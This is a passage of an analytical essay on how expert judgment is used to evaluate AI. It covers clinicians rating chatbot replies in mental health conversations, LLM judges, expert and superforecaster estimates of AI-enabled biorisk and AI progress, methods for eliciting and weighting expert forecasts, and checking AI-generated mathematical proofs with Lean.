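| Chi and colleagues | 2 counselling annotators | Nine behaviours, grouped in three | Scheme with sample replies | Kappa 0.40 to 0.80 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 3 communication specialists | 21 questions, some concrete and some subjective | Brief overview | Kappa 0.11 to 0.84 |
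| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians, 3 per conversation | 30 specific items on suicide risk | Training and repeated feedback | Alpha 0.77 |

The communication specialists had less preparation than the psychiatrists but mostly agreed better, so training cannot be the whole explanation.

Part of the gap is statistical. An ICC or a kappa tends to fall when the items are similar, because raters have less real variation to agree about. Jafari and colleagues used every reply that four capable models produced, most of which were decent. Chi and colleagues chose replies from across the range of endorsement, and Kumar and colleagues drew most of their conversations from the top, middle and bottom of earlier ratings. Equally careful experts would probably have got higher figures in the latter two studies.

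Adding more raters does not make individuals agree, but it does make their average steadier. Pooled over all eight factors, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269. The standard formula for the average of k raters is

k × 0.269 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.269),

which gives 0.52 for three psychiatrists and 0.79 for ten. Many researchers would accept 0.79. It would mean, however, that another ten psychiatrists with the same mix of outlooks would produce a similar average, and not that the ten agreed on what a good reply is.

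High agreement can also mislead. All six clinicians in the second VERA-MH trial worked for Spring Health, the company that wrote the form. Their agreement is good evidence that the form is usable, but weaker evidence that clinicians elsewhere would accept its standards. Jafari and colleagues kept their own training short partly because they feared that, after longer discussion, agreement would reflect conformity to the group. Even among Spring Health's clinicians, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, where one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

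Experts can also agree with each other and still be wrong about how a reply makes the recipient feel. In one of the datasets Kumar and colleagues used, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel. The experts agreed moderately well with each other on questions of this kind, but their median kappa with these people on the six relevant questions was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for crowdworkers.

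The person who receives a reply is the authority on how it makes them feel, so the experts were poor proxies here. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the recipients' ratings and the crowd's, which would make the two look similar even if the crowd had no special insight. That may be right, but it still gives no reason to prefer the experts' guesses.

### How OpenAI used clinicians

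OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with clinicians on its October 2025 update. The company used detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to define good and bad replies in conversations involving psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. More than 170 clinicians from the company's network of nearly 300 helped in at least one other way, such as writing ideal replies or rating the safety of the model's replies.

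Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier models. They judged that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about severe symptoms such as psychosis, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the figure is a raw percentage and can't be compared with the kappas above, which correct for chance agreement. If two clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each calls half of the replies undesirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.48. Kappa falls to 0.19 if each calls only a fifth undesirable, because they would then agree on 68% by chance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an LLM judge and two experts agreed on 78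 to 87% of verdicts about whether a counselling reply was harmful, yet kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a figure for agreement between clinicians, since Jafari and colleagues complain that papers on training with human feedback rarely do. The clinicians' disagreement on about a quarter of replies does not invalidate the reported 52% improvement. If their errors are random, they affect the old and new models alike. But if the clinicians hold different standards, the 52% is an average across those standards, and some clinicians may have seen much less improvement than others.

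OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, excluding those about suicide. The share of replies that complied with its guides rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the new one. The clinicians reported a far smaller change, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, and complying with a guide is a narrower standard than winning a clinician's approval, so the two results may not conflict.

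OpenAI has continued its work with clinicians in 2026. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announces tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that record signs of serious risk in one conversation for use in later ones. Neither post gives a new agreement rate.

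Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when ChatGPT should write such notes, how much earlier conversation matters and how long the model should take it into account. They may well know how long a suicidal crisis tends to last, but their training prepares them less well to judge how much privacy users are willing to give up for this protection.

### When the average describes nobody

Conflicting scores are usually averaged, whether they come from OpenAI's clinicians or a university's. Suppose a man writes that his family would be better off without him, and the chatbot replies kindly and gives him the number of a crisis line. One clinician gives the reply a 5 because it does no harm and points him to help. Another gives it a 3 because it is sound but reads like a leaflet. A third gives it a 1 because it never says that it comes from a machine that cannot assess his risk.

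The three clinicians' scores of 1, 3 and 5 have a mean of 3, which suggests a mediocre reply. The clinician who gave it a 3 had her own reason, which the mean does not record. Without her score, the mean would still be 3, though neither of the other clinicians thought the reply mediocre. A dull reply that all three gave a 3 would have the same mean, so training a model on the averages would treat the two replies as equally good. The mean also depends on who is on the panel. If a clinician who gave the reply a 5 replaced the one who gave it a 1, the mean would rise to 4.3.

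Averaging experts' judgments is easier to defend for probability estimates, because events eventually show who was closer. But no later event will show whether a chatbot's reply should have mentioned that it came from an AI. Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging clinicians' grades a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a chatbot will make and who will suffer from them.

One alternative is to keep all the scores. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* for 57 questions about psychiatric practice that have no single right answer, such as whether to admit someone to hospital against their will. Eight clinicians rated the validity of each of five possible answers from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into probabilities that clinicians would prefer one answer to another, with a margin of uncertainty. They kept questions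 on which the clinicians disagreed because they wanted to record the ambiguity.

This took a lot of clinicians' time, with 657 sets of ratings, or between 11 and 12 per question. It also leaves open which reply the chatbot should send, and it can send only one. Jafari and colleagues suggest responding to strong disagreement between clinicians with more cautious behaviour or human review. They also suggest asking clinicians to state their outlook before rating, so that a crisis line could give more weight to those whose approach suits its callers. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its developers cannot know who will write to it next.

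Another option is adjudication, in which the experts discuss their differences or someone else settles them. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a third psychiatrist reviewed cases where two others disagreed about whether a patient's notes contained enough information. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed any scores that were more than a point apart. They agreed on most, and the researchers averaged the few that remained. The researchers also revised the marking scheme after some discussions raised situations it didn't cover.

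Adjudication takes more expert time, but it works well when one person has overlooked something. When the experts want different things from a chatbot, the adjudicator decides according to their own values, and the result is recorded as if it were a finding. Jafari and colleagues make a similar objection, and one of their psychiatrists remarked that there is no blood test for a good response.

The remaining option is to ask narrower questions. If the three psychiatrists had been asked whether each reply disclosed that it came from an AI, they would presumably have agreed about nearly all 360 replies. They would still have disagreed about how much a missing disclosure mattered. With narrow questions, whoever turns the answers into a score decides that instead of the raters.

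In VERA-MH, a single serious fault in one part of the test earns the worst rating for that part. Failing to ask about safety when a user shows signs of risk counts as a serious fault, and one of the LLM judges gave half of the 90 conversations the worst rating for this reason. A clinician who worries about scaring people off might have written a different rule. Narrow grading forms also miss faults that nobody thought to list, such as a cold tone in a reply that gets every item right.

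Narrow questions seem the best way to establish what a reply contains, because experts can answer them consistently and others can check the answers. The full spread of scores better shows how much clinicians think each fault matters. Someone would still have to choose between the clinicians' views, but others could see that choice.

### What an LLM judge inherits from the experts

Clinicians can read only a tiny share of the conversations people have with chatbots, so developers use LLM judges and check them against experts on a sample. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the median kappa between an LLM judge and the experts was 0.60, about the same as between the experts themselves. The judge tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other (the correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67), probably because vague questions are unclear to models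 as well as specialists.

An LLM judge can appear to do better than the experts it copies. On endorsing, the two judges that Chi and colleagues used had kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 with the average of the two annotators, who had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the judges were superior, and a rough calculation shows why. If kappas are treated as correlations, and each annotator's scores combine a shared view with independent quirks, then annotators who correlate at 0.40 with each other would each correlate at √0.40, or about 0.63, with a judge that captured the shared view perfectly. The same judge would correlate at about 0.76 with their average, because averaging cancels some of the quirks.

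LLM judges do not automatically agree with clinicians. In the first VERA-MH trial, the LLM judge rated chatbots' behaviour as best practice 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. The clinicians rated the behaviour as actively damaging 7% of the time, and the judge never did. For the second trial, Bentley and colleagues gave the judges the same 30-item form as the clinicians, and the main judge reached an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority view. Even then, the four judges tested caught only 77 to 85% of the ratings in which that majority saw a high potential for harm. Because the researchers compared the judges with the majority, a judge could score perfectly while disagreeing with every dissenting clinician.

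Checking AI judges against a single correct label can also favour the wrong judge. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable must still pick one. People and models may break such ties differently, so their agreement partly reflects how they choose between reasonable answers. In a test of five models that rated online comments for toxicity, the judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Clinicians could likewise mark every rating they consider reasonable, though the study did not test this on replies to people in distress.

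LLM judges may also share blind spots with the chatbots they grade, as Chi and colleagues caution, and comparing the judges with experts will reveal these only if the experts can see them. A judge's ratings also do not show how much experts disagree. When Bentley and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same conversations, its ratings agreed almost perfectly, with alphas from 0.92 to 0.98. A judge could be just as consistent whichever expert it was matched to. One matched to the psychiatrist who wanted an explicit reminder would mark down about nine in ten replies for boundaries, while one matched to the safety-first psychiatrist would pass nearly all of them.

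## Asking experts how likely an AI system is to cause serious harm

Forecasters often learn whether they were right, while clinicians who disagree about a chatbot's reply may never find out which of them was. Anyone can check forecasters' calibration over many forecasts, for example by seeing whether events they called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time. Forecasts of serious harm from AI are harder to check because the worst harms have not happened, so nobody has a record of predicting them. The public cannot judge an estimate of the danger either, just as the patient could not judge the answer about ibuprofen.

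### The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, estimated the risk of one such harm. With the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, they recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. The institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 78% of the specialists had a doctorate and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The study also included 22 superforecasters, who were generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

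Everyone estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, first assuming that AI had acquired various capabilities, and then assuming that governments and companies had also adopted safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a specialist test | 1.5% |
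| AI gives half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions, and suppliers of synthetic genetic material would have to screen their customers and orders. The superforecasters' estimates were similar to the specialists'.

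A risk of 0.3% a year means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and a risk of 1.5% means about one every 67 years. A decade without an epidemic would be only slight evidence for the lower figure, because it would happen 97% of the time at the lower risk and 86% of the time at the higher one.

The researchers could, however, check part of the forecast immediately. Respondents thought the risk would be five times as high if AI matched the top virologists, which the median respondent did not expect until after 2030. But when the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, compared existing models with virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level by April 2025, more than five years earlier than the median forecast.

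A later survey suggests that the experts' real estimate had not risen to 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about the same year, and the median estimate was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people. The two groups differed, so the comparison is loose. Still, when a milestone arrives early, an expert can either raise the estimate of the risk or decide that the milestone meant less than it had seemed to. A government that planned to act once AI passed the virology test might find that its advisers no longer thought the test important.

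### When specialists and superforecasters disagree

Specialists and superforecasters have not always agreed as closely as they did in the 2025 study. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a large forecasting tournament in 2022, superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. Catastrophes caused by natural pathogens were an exception, with a median probability of 1% among superforecasters and 0.85% among specialists.

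Parry and colleagues had a rare chance to test which group was more accurate on a related question. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had run a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. Before they knew the results, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete all the core tasks.

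Among beginners, 6.6% of those using only the internet succeeded, compared with 5.2% of those using language models. The median superforecaster had predicted 8% with the internet alone and 16% with language models, and the median virologist had predicted 30% and 40%. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell in between. Every group overestimated how much AI would help, and the virologists were furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard their work is for beginners. If so, they are poor proxies for beginners, however well they know the science.

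This was a single trial, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. Only about four people in one group of the trial (5.2%) and about five in the other (6.6%) succeeded, so the trial could not rule out that the models helped a little. It also tested models from mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed.

Parry and colleagues surveyed the respondents again after the results came out, and 65 of the 77 replied. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents had earlier roughly doubled their estimate, to 0.7%, when asked to imagine a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They evidently thought the trial was one of many things relevant to the risk.

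Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The estimates moved closer together after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. They probably learned from the evidence, but some may also have wanted not to stand out. Jafari and colleagues kept their psychiatrists' training short to limit the same pressure to conform.

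### What forecasts of AI progress have shown

Forecasters made similar mistakes about tests other than the virology test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers are now known. Specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four mathematics and language tests, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Specialists had given AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it achieved, and superforecasters had given it 2.3%.

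Over all 38 questions, though, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, so they did not underestimate progress in every technology. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended current trends.

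*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the institute has since set up to forecast AI progress. The panel began with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organisations, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Experts have mostly expected faster progress than the public has. For instance, the median expert thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public.

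The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives results from a survey conducted in April and May 2026. Two of the survey's questions were about the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest such task by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
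| Year in which AI manages an 8-hour task | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share expecting AI to benefit the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

METR, which measures these task lengths, reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open. So all three groups had expected almost no further progress in the remaining seven months of the year. In an earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert's end-of-2030 forecast for a coding test came true soon after the survey closed.

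The panel also forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter putting the chance at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less. The outcome of a single question can't show whether forecasters are well calibrated, because even when they are, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely will happen.

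Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close for most of that year's AI tests, although forecasters badly underestimated the results of one. But forecasting a test score a few months ahead is easier than forecasting one five years ahead, and forecasting what the score will mean for public safety is harder still.

Experts seem to correct their forecasts. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040, while the public's estimates hardly changed. But forecasters can keep raising their estimates and still underestimate the change.

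Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions to its panel can't be settled by a test score, so the institute asks members to predict what the panel itself will say later. For example, members were asked whether panellists in 2030 would choose the slow, moderate or rapid description of AI progress. According to a discussion beneath *Introducing LEAP*, published by the institute, critics found an error in how the institute had reported a question of this kind, and the institute then corrected it. A forecaster who correctly predicts the panel's answer to such a question scores well even if the panel is wrong about AI.

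### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's test questions

Researchers can use structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' estimates, instead of taking the median of a survey. The oldest well-known procedure is Delphi, which the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. After a few rounds, or when the answers stop changing much, the facilitator reports the group's result, usually the median. Anonymity gives a junior researcher less reason to defer to a famous professor.

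The IDEA protocol adds open discussion to this. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps its letters stand for. A diverse group of experts first *investigate* the question independently and make private estimates. They then compare their answers and *discuss* the differences with a facilitator. Finally, each expert makes a second anonymous *estimate*, and the organisers *aggregate* these. For a quantity, experts usually give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the extremes first makes people less likely to fix on one number and stay close to it.

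The discussion lets experts share evidence that others lack and find out where they have understood the question differently. They don't have to reach agreement. This would help with AI forecasts, because panellists disagreed about what counted as "substantially" assisting in the question about Millennium Prize Problems. If half a panel interprets a question differently from the other half, the median of their estimates isn't a reliable answer to either version.

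In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, researchers tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 people of varying expertise into eight groups and later compared their estimates with what happened. Pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and a second round of estimates, made after discussion, improved both. However, the researchers could soon observe these events, and discussion may not help as much with a catastrophe nobody has seen.

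Delphi and IDEA can give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, proposed testing the experts and giving more weight to those who do well. In his method, the Classical Model, experts answer calibration questions from their own field before the real ones. The organisers know the answers to the calibration questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, called quantiles. The expert should think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

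An epidemiologist might say that a country's measles cases last year had a 5% chance of being below 600, a 50% chance of being below 1,000 and a 95% chance of being below 2,000. These three values mark out four intervals, and over many questions the true answers should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
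| Below the 5% quantile | 5% | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 45% | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 5% | 1 | 3 |

With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside an expert's range. Expert A was surprised twice and Expert B six times, so B's ranges were much too narrow. To score this, Cooke measures how far the observed shares *s* are from the expected shares *p*:

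D = Σ s × ln(s / p).

For Expert A, D is 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.044. For Expert B, it is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or about 0.75. Multiplying D by twice the number of questions gives 0.89 for A and 15.0 for B. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this quantity would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* defines it equivalently as a p-value. The score is about 0.83 for Expert A and 0.002 for Expert B.

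A well-calibrated expert could still give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and weights the experts by the result. If A and B were equally informative, B would get about 0.2% of the weight. Even if B were three times as informative, B would get less than 1%, so narrower ranges would not make up for B's poor calibration. Organisers can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

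### Whether weighting experts works

Many experts do badly on these tests. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke looked at 33 applications of the method between 2006 and 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. These experts were assessing quantities in their own fields, so a job title or a doctorate is weak evidence that someone's probabilities are well calibrated.

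Weighting experts by performance seems to improve on an equal vote. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of reaching a single best guess, with a plain average of the experts' middle values as the baseline. Taking the experts' uncertainty into account, by combining their whole distributions with equal weights and using the middle value of the result, improved predictions by 29%. Using performance weights instead doubled the improvement to 58%.

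The usual objection to performance weights is that organisers have often tested them on the same questions they used to set them, which favours performance weights. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when tested this way. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this with different splits. Performance weights still won in 26 of the same 33 studies on a combined measure of calibration and information. However, they won because they were more informative, and they were somewhat less well calibrated than equal weights. Someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

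Real tests on later events are rare. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, which concerned invasive carp in Lake Erie, also tested performance weights on held-back calibration questions. The weights did somewhat worse on those than on the questions used to set them, but still beat equal weights. Cooke co-wrote much of this research, and the evidence would be more persuasive if more of it came from people without a stake in the method.

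With only ten questions, scores also depend heavily on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of being surprised three or more times. If that expert's counts were 2, 4, 3 and 1, they would score only 0.31 and get well under half of A's weight purely by chance. More questions would help, but somebody has to write them, and Hanea and Nane already call the method fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

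The hardest problem in forecasting AI catastrophe is finding test questions that resemble the real one. Organisers could ask biosecurity experts about last year's laboratory accidents or next year's test scores, but experts who answer those well may have no special insight into an unprecedented disaster. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risks. The most and least accurate forecasters gave much the same range of estimates, so weighting by accuracy would not have changed the overall estimate much.

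Test questions can still identify experts who are right only half the time when they say they are 95% sure. There is little reason to trust such an expert's estimate of a 0.3% chance of serious harm.

### Why more experts may add little

One could also survey more experts instead of choosing among them, and take the median of their forecasts. This works well when their errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual, a large gain. But taking the median can't remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone in that tournament underestimated AI progress.

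Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The average of n experts then has an error with variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For independent experts, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/n. So n correlated experts provide as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts provide as much as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent experts. A hundred provide as much as 1.98, and adding more can never bring the total above 2.

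Nobody knows how correlated biosecurity experts' estimates are. The correlation is probably well above zero, since the experts read the same papers and the organisers found some of them at the same few workshops. People who thought AI posed no biological risk would have had less reason to attend those workshops.

It usually helps to include experts who would make different mistakes. Suppose that five of the ten came from another field, and that errors correlated at 0.5 within each field but only 0.1 between fields. The ten would then be worth about 2.9 independent experts, more than a hundred experts from one field would be worth. This is a good reason to include superforecasters even when they know little virology, although their errors on AI progress have clearly overlapped with everyone else's.

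Experts' errors may not be independent even when their forecasts differ widely. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in their panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Even with that much disagreement, nearly all the experts could be too low. Similarly, if experts gave dates from 2030 to 2050 for something that happened in 2026, they would disagree by decades and all be too late.

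Adding forecasters can make a forecast worse if the new ones are less skilled. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a contest between ten professional forecasters and AI forecasting systems. A team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 0.26 points a question, a gap that could be due to chance. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed by 12.08 points.

Those results also raise the possibility of asking AI systems how dangerous AI is. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but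 the institute makes the same point and plans a new round of human forecasts.

The more serious limitation here concerns conditional questions, such as how the risk would change if AI passed a virology test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tried AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the biological risk study consisted largely of conditional questions, and neither AI systems nor people have a record of forecasting unprecedented disasters. Systems trained on much the same text may also share errors with each other and with the experts who wrote it.

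### Why a probability does not settle what risk is acceptable

Even if all these problems were solved and everyone accepted that the risk was 0.3%, they could still disagree about whether to tolerate it. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

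Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. The experts in the biological risk study did this, and it is a sensible division of labour. But Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that probability well enough.

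Heather Douglas gave Rudner's answer more substance in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), showing that scientists face the same choice long before they report a result. In research on whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline cases as tumours makes regulators less likely to miss a danger and more likely to restrict something harmless. Pathologists have to lean one way or the other, and the final probability does not show which way they leaned.

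Forecasts of AI risk also involve such choices. The researchers had to decide how many deaths made an epidemic count (100,000), whom to ask, and how to combine the answers. If five experts put a risk at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 1.3%. The median limits the influence of one very high estimate, whether it comes from an alarmist or from someone who has seen something the others missed. How bad the harm would be partly determines which is worse, giving an alarmist too much weight or ignoring a correct warning.

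Converting a probability into expected harm requires further judgements. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a scenario in which help from AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. These figures imply an average of 2 million deaths per epidemic and $12 million in damage per death. Virologists can help estimate the number of deaths, but their expertise does not help in setting a dollar value on a life.

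An expected number of deaths also leaves open how to weigh a small chance of a disaster against a steady run of smaller losses. In most years nobody would die in such an epidemic, and in a very few years millions would. Some people think that 10,000 expected deaths are equally bad however they are distributed, while others would pay much more to avoid the disaster. Experts and the public often rank risks differently for reasons like these, including the risks of automated driving and medical AI.

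People can also accept the experts' estimates and still disagree about the safeguards. Williams and colleagues' median expert estimated that the safeguards would lower the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people from 1.25% to 0.4%, saving at least 850 expected lives a year. One version of the safeguards required developers to keep their most advanced models proprietary, so a researcher who depends on free, downloadable models could believe these figures and still object to it. Someone living in a crowded city with few hospitals could think that even a 0.4% risk was far too high.

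## Checking AI-written mathematics that few people can read

A mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, so nobody has to wait for events to find out whether it is right. But experts may still be unable to complete the check. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes how referees at the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, spent years on Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. They could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

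AI systems now produce difficult proofs faster than people can read them. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. By the next day, OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software can check proofs. Most people, including most mathematicians, have to take such a result on trust, as the patient did with her answer about ibuprofen.

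The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. Ripples converging at the center of a round pond can throw up a spike far taller than any of them, but the spike soon collapses. Roughly, the conjecture is that extreme focusing never lasts, so a wave is smoother on average over time than at its worst moment. Human mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019, according to the Bulgarian news report *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* from Dir.bg. OpenAI's proof covers every dimension.

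### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how Lean works. Someone first defines even numbers in Lean's language, where n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. They then state that if a and b are even, a + b is even. In the proof, a = 2k and b = 2m, so a + b = 2(k + m). Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, theorems it has already checked, or basic rules of logic, and reports an error if a step does not.

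A long proof works the same way with many more steps. Lean does not tire or defer to a famous name, and it makes no difference whether any person could follow the argument. A reader who trusts Lean's small core program can therefore skip the proof, but not the statement. The local smoothing conjecture has roughly this form:

size of the wave over a stretch of time ≤ C × size of the initial disturbance.

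Both sizes take account of sharp peaks or roughness, and a single number C has to work for every wave. If a translator accidentally allowed a different C for each wave, any wave would satisfy the inequality with a large enough C, and Lean would accept a short, correct proof of a theorem with almost no content. The faulty version differs from the real one only in the order of "for every wave" and "there is a C", so only someone who knows what Sogge meant would spot the mistake.

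Definitions in shared libraries need the same care, because an error in one could affect every theorem that uses it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), recommends one way to reduce the experts' work. Labs would supply a short "challenge file" containing the statement to be proved, and a program called comparator would confirm that the long proof establishes exactly that statement. An expert could then read only the challenge file and let the computer check the proof.

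People still have to read AI-written mathematics, even when it comes with a formal proof. On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The other results had no complete Lean proof, so their correctness depended on human readers. Within those four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

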